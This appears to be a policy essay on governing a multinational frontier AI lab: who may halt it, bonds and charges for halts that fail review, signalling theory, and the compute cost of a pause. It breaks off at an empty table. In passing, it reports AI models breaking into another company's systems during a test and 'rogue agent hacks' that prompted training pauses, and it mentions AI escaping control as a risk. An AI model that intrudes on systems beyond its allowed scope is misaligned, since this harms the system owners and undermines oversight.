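# Bonds and cost-bearing for members who halt a shared AI lab

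## A shared AI lab and the right to halt it

A shared AI lab is a frontier AI project that several states own and govern jointly. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, and training them takes chips, electricity and staff on a scale that few governments would want to pay for alone. No such lab exists yet. International plans for controlling computing power have not gone beyond concepts and early talks, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But several researchers have proposed designs for a shared lab, partly so that somebody could slow or stop the work if it became dangerous.

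A halt is a temporary stop to training or deployment that one member state, or a small group of them, triggers on safety grounds. A review body (a panel or council) later upholds the halt if it met the test that the members had agreed on. In the meantime, chips that the members have paid for sit idle, and the lab's output is delayed. A treaty drafter has to decide whether the halting member should pay for any of this if the review body does not uphold the halt, and whether that member should post a bond, which is money it sets aside in advance and loses if the halt fails review.

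### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill worked out one design in some detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects to be wrong on many specifics. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The design's name, "Intelsat for AGI", refers to the satellite consortium that governments set up in the 1960s.

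The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would buy equity, which would determine their votes. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get a share of the profits and no vote.

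Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Based on equity alone, the US and all the other founders together have 67% of the vote, just over the threshold, and no group can reach it without the US. MacAskill's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would let any four of the nine founders block a major decision. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement.

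Pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Under the draft, the US could therefore probably decide alone whether to pause and when to restart, unless the project's safety policy, which does need a two-thirds vote, set a different rule. This gap is strange because the ability to pause is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting the project. He thinks that being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

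Under MacAskill's proposal, half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and all of them would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. He wants the switches to guard against the US seizing full control of the data centres once AGI exists. For the same reason, he would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

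A safety halt would use the same hardware for a different purpose. MacAskill's one line on the switches does not specify whether a government could press one alone, how long the chips would stay off or who could turn them back on. The draft treaty text does not mention the switches or set a charge for using them. New Zealand might therefore be able to stop a project in which it owns a percent or two, and the draft has no clause on who would pay for the halt.

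### How other designs guard against a bad stop

Designers of AI projects have noticed that people can misuse a power to stop, and their remedies set who may act and for how long. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes pause protocols for a project that the US government runs alone. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run through one designated contact person. A written justification might follow within the hour. If the threat looked credible, the board and a senior official would be told within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could pose as a worried engineer, and so requires a senior signature for any pause longer than an hour. The protocols do not charge anyone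 for halting a run. The arrangement suits a single organisation, where whoever stops the run has a boss, but it is a poor fit for sovereign states, which have no higher authority over them.

Earlier shared-lab proposals offer less on this point. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one treaty-based lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It would expand its models slowly and stop building whenever it could not prove them safe. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but the main text contains no voting rule and does not name anyone who could order a stop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares three ways for a US-led group of allies to vote: by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes partly weighted by funding. He argues that all three risk gridlock or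 the US being outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide and the allies to be notified and consulted. An unhappy ally could object or leave, but could not order a halt.

Another approach is to require more parties to agree to a stop. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips that run only with a signed licence. They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop running only if all of them refused to sign. This is a good defence against one state's wrongful stop, but it is the opposite of a right to halt, because a single reckless state could keep a dangerous run going.

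Where money is involved, the incentive is to stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain serious incidents. Disobeying could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force meanwhile, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill provides no compensation if the order proves wrong.

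In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Only two proposals, the Kill Switch Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, consider the harm a stop could cause, and both consider only disruption to critical infrastructure. Neither addresses who should pay for a mistaken stop.

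No published AI proposal appears to require a state to pay for halting a shared lab. Searches of AI governance preprints find none, though a government memo or little-read policy paper may contain one. For now, any payment rule for a shared AI lab has to be drawn by analogy from other fields, and no one has tried such a rule on a lab of this kind.

### Two errors and who bears them

A halt rule can go wrong by stopping safe work or by failing to stop dangerous work. Both failures happen with machines far simpler than a data centre. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the stop button. He died ten days later. Railways have the opposite problem of needless alarms. One British operator counted 219 malicious uses of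 the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. A 1933 alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. British law still fines people who set off an alarm "without reasonable cause", but not those who had reasonable cause for an alarm that turns out to be false.

Bigger stops cost more, and much of the cost falls on people who had no part in the decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. It is still hard to say whether the stop was wrongful, because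 the court objected to the department's reasoning but did not find that the rigs were safe.

There is similar doubt about a recent case in AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the flaw behind the order was narrow and already known, while the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the flaw. The company and its users bore the cost of those weeks. The filter ended the dispute, and Perez reports no ruling on whether the order had been right. At a shared lab, engineers could easily resolve a halt in the same way before the review body has decided anything.

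Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. This figure cannot establish whether failing to halt a dangerous system is more common than needlessly halting a safe one, because the underlying database collects harms and near-harms and would not normally include needless halts.

In a shared AI lab, the two errors would harm different people. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless halt wastes $1 billion of computing time. If members split losses according to MacAskill's equity shares, the US loses $520 million. The other eight founders own a little under 2% each on average, so one that halts the lab would typically lose about $19 million. The basic case for a charge is that the member that halts the lab bears so little of the loss.

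If dangerous work continues, a system that escaped control or helped someone build a weapon could hurt people in every member state, whatever its stake in the lab, and in countries that never joined. A government that halts the lab in time therefore protects many people who are not its citizens and will not pay it for doing so. If it considers only its own interest, it will count only a small part of the halt's costs and benefits. A charge for halting makes it account for the costs to others but not the benefits to them, so the charge could lead a state that already halts the lab too rarely to do so even less often.

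### The comparison with a court order

Courts have long used interim injunctions, which are orders that usually forbid someone to do something until a full trial can decide the dispute. For example, a company that claims a rival's new product copies its design may ask a judge to block sales now, because a trial may take years. In a US federal court, the judge considers how likely the company is to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, how the hardship to each side compares, and where the public interest lies. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Courts also commonly require the applicant to promise to compensate the other side, or to put up security, in case the order proves unjustified.

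The final outcome of a case can differ from an interim order. The data firm hiQ won an interim order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's data-collection software, and an appeals court affirmed it twice. Perez recounts that the dispute ended more than five years after it began, with a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A halt at a shared lab is much like a preliminary injunction. Somebody stops an activity on incomplete evidence, others lose money while they wait, and a later decision may go against whoever asked for the stop. Injunction law is useful because it already has rules for who pays in that case, but the fit is imperfect. A judge screens the request before anything stops, whereas a halting member would stop the lab first and explain itself afterwards, so a charge would have to deter some of the halts a judge would have refused. In a commercial dispute, the parties in court also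 usually bear most of the loss from a wrong guess, whereas most of the people at risk from a failure to halt frontier AI would have no part in the decision.

A drafter who wants to borrow from the courts must first decide what the payment is for. It might compensate the other members, discourage careless halts, or serve as a costly signal, an act that others believe because someone insincere would find it too expensive. The drafter then needs to estimate what a halt costs and decide whether a government that acts for safety should owe anything at all. If it should, the treaty must specify when the debt arises. It must also specify whether payment is due both for an honest alarm that proves false and for a halt called to gain bargaining power, though the two may look alike from outside. The other members will want the payment secured, since a sovereign state that loses the dispute may be unwilling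 to pay. The drafter also has to find out whom the charge would deter, because a sum that the United States would hardly notice might be enough to keep New Zealand from halting the lab.

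## Decide what the payment is meant to do

A payment could be meant to compensate the other members, discourage careless or obstructive halts, or make a halt believable. Each aim calls for a different sum, paid in different circumstances, so it is hard for one sum to serve all three.

Suppose again that a needless halt wastes $1 billion of computing time, and that the halting member owns 2% of the lab. Full compensation would be the $980 million that the other members lose. An honest mistake costs them as much as a ploy does, so if compensation is the aim, the halting member should pay whenever the review body does not uphold the halt.

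The charge needed to deter a halt depends on what the halting member hopes to gain. If a government expects a halt to win it $50 million in concessions, a $60 million charge that it is sure to pay should deter it, whatever the halt costs everyone else and whoever receives the money. The charge should apply only to the kinds of halt that members want to discourage. A government that halted the lab after studying the evidence carefully, and turned out to be wrong, has used its right to halt as intended, and charging it would discourage others from doing the same.

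If the payment is meant to make a halt believable, the money has to be at risk from the moment the halt begins. The chips stop whether or not anyone believes the halting member, but belief can affect whether the other members send engineers to look for the fault or spend the time lobbying for a restart. Their belief matters most when the halting member is relying on secret intelligence that it cannot share. The right sum is one that only a sincere government would risk, and it need not be close to $980 million.

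Courts use the same payment to compensate and to deter. *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (Brooks and Schwartz, 2005) explains why this can work. When it is unclear who is in the right, a company whose conduct harms someone else gets all the benefits of that conduct but discounts the harm by the chance that the law is on its side. An interim injunction lets the harmed party decide whether to stop the conduct. If that party must reimburse the company after losing the case, it has reason to weigh the full cost of stopping against the full benefit. In a shared lab, the same rule would give a member reason to weigh the full cost of a halt but not the full benefit, because most of the benefit of a justified halt would go to other countries.

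### How a cost makes a claim believable

The economic theory of costly signals grew out of a problem in hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell in advance which applicants are productive. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and the other produces 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the more productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

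A less productive worker can earn 1 without education or net 2 − *y\** with it, so education is not worthwhile if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y\**/2 with education, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore completely separates the two groups. This works only because the signal costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same and brought everyone the same reward, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

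The sorting can also leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equal in size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units of the signal for the higher wage, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.25 after the cost of signaling.

The cost need not differ between the two kinds of sender. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) also describes a case in which both pay the same cost but differ in some other way, such as how much they gain. A government that fears a catastrophe may value a halt more than one that wants leverage, though a drafter could hardly rely on that difference.

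*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to threats between states and distinguished two kinds of cost. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a public commitment and expect voters to punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

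Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising troops both costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible. A halt at a shared lab is somewhat similar. The halting member loses its own share of the idle compute but may gain bargaining power, so its loss does not prove that it is sincere.

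In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extended Fearon's scheme by classifying costs according to whether the sender pays them up front or later, and whether they depend on what the sender does next, which gives four combinations. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. A fallout shelter is a reducible cost because the government pays for it now but recovers some of the expense, through lower losses, if it carries out a threat to fight. Quek points out that President Kennedy announced civil defence measures during the Berlin crisis of 1961, although they would have done little to help the US win a battle.

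Quek does not discuss AI or halts, but the payments that a treaty might require fit the scheme fairly well.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later events? | Version for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Up front | No | A fee that the lab never returns |
| Instalment | Later | No | A duty to pay for idle compute, whatever the verdict |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A promise to pay if the halt fails review |
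| Reducible | Up front | Yes | A bond that the member recovers if the review body upholds the halt |

Quek's scheme is an imperfect fit for the bond. Its senders recover their money by carrying out their own threat, but a halting member recovers its bond only if the review body agrees with it. Posting a bond therefore suggests that a government expects to win the review, which is not quite the same as believing the danger is real. A government with good evidence but little faith in the panel might not post one.

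Quek also draws on psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. A state that has already paid may therefore become more determined to carry out its threat. This helps make threats credible, but at a shared lab it could lead a government to keep defending a halt after its own engineers had concluded that the alarm was false.

### What Quek's experiments found

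In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one of the four types of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. In the reducible-cost version, X had already paid and would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat. Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

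| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and strongly tied hands made the threat more believable than no cost did. High instalment costs also raised the rating, but the gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.147). Low costs did not help under any of these three mechanisms. Ratings dipped slightly, which would fit Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, but the dips were also small enough to be chance. Only for reducible costs did the rating rise clearly at each step, from no cost to low and from low to high (p < 0.001).

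These results look encouraging for bonds, especially small ones, but the first column is a reason for caution. A cost of zero should get the same rating under every mechanism, since X pays nothing and gets nothing back. Yet the average ratings at zero cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. With about 140 people in each group, a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, so the wording itself probably influenced the answers. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating and so had the most room to improve. At the highest cost they did about as well as tied hands, so the experiment gives little reason to think a large bond is more convincing than a large and credible promise to pay.

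The participants were also members of the public reading about imaginary countries. Quek cites an earlier study in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. But in Quek's earlier experiments, where participants played a game for real rewards, sinking a cost did not make the other side more likely to back down. Diplomats judging a safety halt would know a good deal about the government behind it, and no experiment has tested whether a bond would change their minds.

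### Where signals about AI are too weak

Researchers have applied Quek's four types to AI. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and investments in more interpretable models as reducible costs. Patell and Guest (2026) come closer to the idea of a bond in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A rival that was not convinced might start a war to prevent the US from gaining that lead.

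In Patell and Guest's model, the US is either restrained or aggressive, and only the US knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the US acquires its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Sunk and instalment costs don't work as signals here, because an aggressive US has more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, and so will bear any such cost that a restrained US would. Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that public opinion could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant US might no longer care what other governments thought.

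They consider reducible costs more promising, and their main example is an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and the US forfeits them if it breaks its promise. In the basic version of the model, an aggressive US makes the deposit too. The rival never learns which kind of government it faces, but it can relax anyway if the deposit is worth at least as much as domination. An escrow can therefore deter bad behaviour without revealing anybody's motives. A halt bond could likewise deter obstructive members who would rather not lose the money, even if the review panel learns nothing from it.

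Patell and Guest see three difficulties with an escrow. It is unclear when the US should get its assets back, because it could wait for their return and then attack. The amount is also hard to choose, since a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. And an aggressive US might take the assets back by force.

A halt bond largely avoids the first problem, because the review ends. It also has less to outweigh, since an obstructive halt would normally be worth far less than world domination. But if a member had a secret national programme nearly as advanced as the lab, a few months' delay might be worth more to it than any bond its parliament would approve. A fixed sum in dollars would also deter members less as AI made them richer.

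### A model of the decision to halt

A simple model shows how the size of the charge affects different members. A member halts the lab if

V > (1 − q) × m × F

Here V is what the halt is worth to the member whether or not the review body upholds it, q is the chance that the body upholds it, and F is the sum the member forfeits if it doesn't. The multiplier m measures how much losing a dollar burdens the member's budget, so the loss burdens a government with m = 10 ten times as much as one with m = 1. All the figures below are invented.

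Suppose two members are equally rich, both with m = 1. The sincere one values the halt at $200 million and has a 70% chance of winning the review. The obstructive one values it at $150 million and has a 10% chance. The sincere member will halt if the bond is below about $667 million, and the obstructive member only if it is below about $167 million. Any bond between these figures deters only the obstructive member.

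A nonrefundable fee would distinguish between the two members much less reliably. Both would lose the whole sum whatever the verdict, so the fee would have to be between $150 million and $200 million to deter only the member with the weaker case. A drafter who did not know exactly what each side stood to gain would probably miss that range. The bond works better because the member with the stronger case expects to lose less of it, which is the cost difference that Spence's theory requires.

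The fee would also be harder on sincere members. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates the share of their gains that senders use up proving themselves. For one family of models the share is B/(B + S), where B measures how strongly the reward responds to a better reputation, and S measures how much less signalling costs better senders. If B and S are equal, half of the gains are lost, and the share lost falls as S grows. The formula does not apply directly to a halt, and a fee paid to the other members would be transferred rather than wasted. Still, it suggests why a payment that sincere members usually recover is better than one they always lose.

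The result changes when the sincere member is poor. Suppose every member is charged $100 million, and the sincere member now has m = 10. Its expected cost, weighted by what the loss means to its budget, is 0.3 × 10 × $100 million, or $300 million. The halt is worth only $200 million to it, so it doesn't halt the lab. The rich, obstructive member expects to lose 0.9 × 1 × $100 million, or $90 million, and halts the lab to gain $150 million.

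Changing the size of the flat charge does not solve this. Below about $67 million both members halt, and above about $167 million neither does. In between, only the obstructive member halts. With these values, a flat charge can deter the obstructive member without deterring the sincere one only if a dollar matters less than four times as much to the sincere member as to the obstructive one.

Charging the rich member $200 million and the poor one $20 million reverses both decisions. Considering each country as either sincere or obstructive shows that the drafter does not need to know which it is. The costs in the table are in millions of dollars, weighted by m.

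| Member | Value of the halt | Expected cost at a flat $100m | Decision | Expected cost at $200m (rich) or $20m (poor) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, poor | 200 | 300 | Stays silent | 60 | Halts |
| Sincere, rich | 200 | 30 | Halts | 60 | Halts |
| Obstructive, poor | 150 | 900 | Stays silent | 180 | Stays silent |
| Obstructive, rich | 150 | 90 | Halts | 180 | Stays silent |

Under the flat charge, the rich member halts whatever its motives and the poor member never halts, so the decision depends only on wealth. When the charge is equally burdensome for both members, the decision depends on the value of the halt and the strength of the case.

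*Inequality, Lobbying, and Resource Allocation* (Esteban and Ray, 2006) models a similar problem in lobbying. A government wants to give a limited number of licences to the most productive applicants, but it cannot observe anyone's productivity or wealth. Productive applicants have more reason to lobby hard, while rich ones can more easily afford to. The government cannot tell whether an applicant is spending heavily because the licence is worth more to them or because they are rich, so it makes bad decisions even though it is honest. A treaty drafter is in a better position because national budgets are mostly public, so the drafter can take them into account when setting the charge.

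Higher stakes could make the confusion worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models senders who differ both in the trait observers care about and in their ability to game the signal. As the stakes rise, signals reveal more about gaming ability and less about the trait. If a lab is valuable enough, the members most willing to post a bond might be those best at handling the review panel.

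The model also depends heavily on the quality of the review. If the panel ruled at random, the sincere member and the obstructive one would each have a 50% chance of winning. Even with the adjusted charges, both would expect a weighted loss of $100 million, and both would halt. The model leaves out embarrassment at home and damage to alliances, either of which might matter more to a government than the money.

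### Paying for a halt that protects everyone

Economists would call a justified halt a public good, because it protects every member whether or not they helped provide it. If several governments notice the same warning sign, each would rather another acted on it and risked having to pay.

Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous run would do $20 billion of harm across the membership, and a needless halt would waste $1 billion. As a group, the members should want a halt, because it avoids $2 billion of expected harm at an expected cost of $900 million. Now suppose the member with the warning owns 2% of the lab and would suffer 2% of the harm, and the review body upholds a halt only if the danger was real. If members aren't charged for halts that are not upheld, this member compares $40 million of avoided harm with $18 million of wasted computing time, and it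 halts the run. If it has to compensate the other members for such a halt, it compares $40 million with $900 million and says nothing. It would keep quiet unless it thought the chance of danger was above 71%, whereas the group would want a halt above 5%.

This is a strong argument against aiming for full compensation. A member whose share of the lab matches its share of the danger already has the right incentive to weigh the lab against the danger, even though both shares are small. But a halt may also bring that member private gains, such as concessions in a trade dispute, and these are the reason to charge it anything. The charge should therefore be large enough to cancel those gains, but it need not match the other members' losses.

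Another remedy is to reward halts that the review body upholds. If the reward is R, a member halts when

V + q × m × R > (1 − q) × m × F

With a flat bond of $200 million and a reward of $60 million, the sincere poor member now weighs $620 million of expected benefit against $600 million of expected cost, so it halts. The obstructive rich member weighs $156 million against $180 million, so it does not. The reward corrects for the difference in wealth without any adjustment to the bond, because extra money also means more to a poor country. This assumes that the poor country can raise the $200 million deposit, which it may not be able to do.

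For a member with no other stake in the outcome, V is zero and m cancels out. It will halt if its chance of being upheld is greater than F/(F + R), however rich or poor it is. If the bond and the reward are equal, it needs to be more than 50% confident of being upheld. For it to halt on a 5% chance of catastrophe, the reward would have to be about 20 times the bond, for example $200 million against $10 million.

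A reward that large would attract members with no safety concerns, since they would profit on average with even a 10% chance of winning the review. If the review body upholds a halt only when the danger turns out to be real, no combination of bond and reward can both encourage halts over unlikely catastrophes and discourage halts that are unlikely to be upheld. The conflict eases if the review body instead judges whether the warning was reasonable at the time, because a member can be fairly sure of its evidence for a 5% risk even though the danger will probably not turn out to be real.

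Rewards have other drawbacks. The money would presumably come from the other members, who would then have a reason to reject justified halts. A government whose engineers found a flaw early might also keep it secret until it could call a halt and collect the reward, even if telling the lab privately would have been enough. A modest reward seems safer. The lab could reimburse the halting member for its own share of the idle compute and the cost of presenting its case, so that a government would not lose money on a justified halt.

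## Work out what a halt costs

The examples so far assumed that a needless halt wastes $1 billion of computing time. The true figure depends on how many chips stop, for how long, and what other work they could do in the meantime. Idle compute is usually the largest measurable cost, while staff time and restarting add smaller amounts. Delay cost includes postponed revenue, postponed public benefits and any lead lost to rivals outside the lab. It could exceed all the other costs combined, but nobody knows how to measure it well.

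### The price of an idle chip

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, have a public rental market. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, and cites a median near $3.39. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. In November 2026, the median was $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100 and some cheaper models.

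A shared lab might own its chips instead of renting them. A price survey by IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a rack of 72 new Nvidia chips costs about $5.7 million to deploy and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. This comes to $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of chip use. If the lab writes off the rack over five years, deployment alone costs $1.81 per chip-hour, whether or not the chips are running. Running costs add 38 to 65 cents. Switching the chips off therefore saves at most about a quarter of the cost.

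The bill should use either the owner's cost, which is what the members spent, or the rent, which is roughly what someone else would have paid to use the chips. Rent already covers electricity, so the bill should not add it again. A price of $3 per chip per hour is close to both the owner's cost and the median H100 rent. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, or about $101 million for 14 days. Other prices would change the total considerably.

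| Price per chip-hour | Basis | 100,000 chips for a day | For 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Median for chips from 2020 to 2023 | $3.8m | $53.8m |
| $3.00 | Round figure near an owner's cost | $7.2m | $100.8m |
| $3.39 | One median for the H100 | $8.1m | $113.9m |
| $5.45 | Median for chips since 2024 | $13.1m | $183.1m |

A frontier lab would mostly use new chips, which is a reason to use the last row. But $5.45 is a posted price for renting on demand, and a customer who wanted 100,000 chips for several years would probably negotiate a lower one. At $3 an hour, about a million chips would have to sit idle for 14 days to waste $1 billion.

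### What the lab saves or reuses

A lab that halts a training run can still use its chips for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks, partly because its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold but kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

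The lab could also use the chips to serve customers. By September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chips freed by a halt then would have had paying customers to serve. Renting them to outsiders would be harder. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes almost no available rental capacity in early 2026, so the lab could find renters, but a lab that guards its model weights might not want outsiders on its machines, especially for only two weeks.

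In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving chips in this way. In their illustrative figures, work on more capable models falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to customers. They also assume 7% of the chips are normally idle because they are spares, under repair or in racks that have not started work. A charge for a halt should exclude this idle share, which would reduce the $101 million to about $94 million.

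If half of the 100,000 chips move to work that is just as valuable, the cost of the 14 days falls to $50.4 million. If the new work is worth only half as much as the training, the cost is $75.6 million. The lab's options for reassigning chips depend on the scope of the halt. If the order stops one run, the lab is free to reassign the chips. If it also covers deployment, the lab can't use them to serve customers. A kill switch that shuts down a whole data centre leaves no chips to reassign. A treaty could make halts much cheaper by letting members stop a single run.

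Staff costs are a smaller concern. If the lab employs 2,000 people at an average of $500,000 a year, 14 days of their time costs about $38 million, but many of them would spend the halt investigating the alarm. Engineers can also move to other work fairly quickly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. If one person in ten had nothing useful to do, the loss would be about $3.8 million.

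Restarting is also fairly cheap, because labs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model and its training state from which a run can resume. If the lab saves one every hour and a member cuts the power without warning, the lab repeats at most an hour of work, which costs $300,000 in the example. A day of testing before the run resumes costs another $7.2 million.

Some expenses that follow a halt should not be counted in its cost. After its pause, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. A shared lab that adopted such a system after a halt would presumably do so because the system was worth having, whether or not the review body upheld the halt.

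### One run or the whole lab

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. A commenter there points out that the largest models may still have used more.

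An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. That would occupy 100,000 H100s for 29 days and cost $208 million at $3 per chip-hour. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so a 14-day halt could last longer than the same run on 100,000 of them.

A whole lab uses far more chips than one run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. OpenAI's share would be 2 to 3 million. A lab that size could do 10²⁶ operations in a day to a day and a half if it used every chip for one run. Idling all its chips for 14 days would cost $2 billion to $3 billion at $3 per H100-hour. The comparison with a single run mixes two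 companies and two years, but it suggests that halting one ordinary run would cost tens of millions of dollars, perhaps less if the lab reassigned the chips quickly, while shutting down everything would cost billions.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more computing power. Halting one run may therefore delay the lab very little if researchers can keep experimenting elsewhere, but a halt that stopped all research could set the lab back a lot even if it left few chips idle. The progress lost per day may also grow, since McCandlish expects that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research.

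### The cost of arriving later

Suppose a new model would bring the lab $2 billion a year, and a halt delays its release by two weeks. If sales start and end two weeks later, the lab loses only the interest on the delayed revenue. At 5% a year, that is $3.8 million for each year of sales. If a rival's better model will end those sales on a fixed date anyway, the lab loses two weeks of revenue, or $77 million. The second figure is 20 times the first, and which loss the lab bears depends entirely on what competitors do.

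Public benefits are even harder to price. A halt might delay a medical discovery the model would have made, but nobody can identify the discovery in advance. The halt also delays any harm the model would have done.

Lost lead can be roughly measured in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, delayed its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He considers this a very substantial delay, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 14-day halt would use up about 4% to 8% of a lead of that size over China if the rivals kept working and the lab never caught up. The loss would be smaller if the rivals also slowed down, or if they relied on copying the lab's models.

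A day of lead has no market price, and governments would disagree about its value. Also, part of the reason for having a lead is to give the lab time to stop when something looks wrong. The table below uses an invented figure of $25 million a day, as if the members had agreed on it. It leaves out postponed revenue, because rivals' gains might already account for it.

| Item in the 14-day example | Change | Total | How well the lab could measure it |
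|---|---|---|---|
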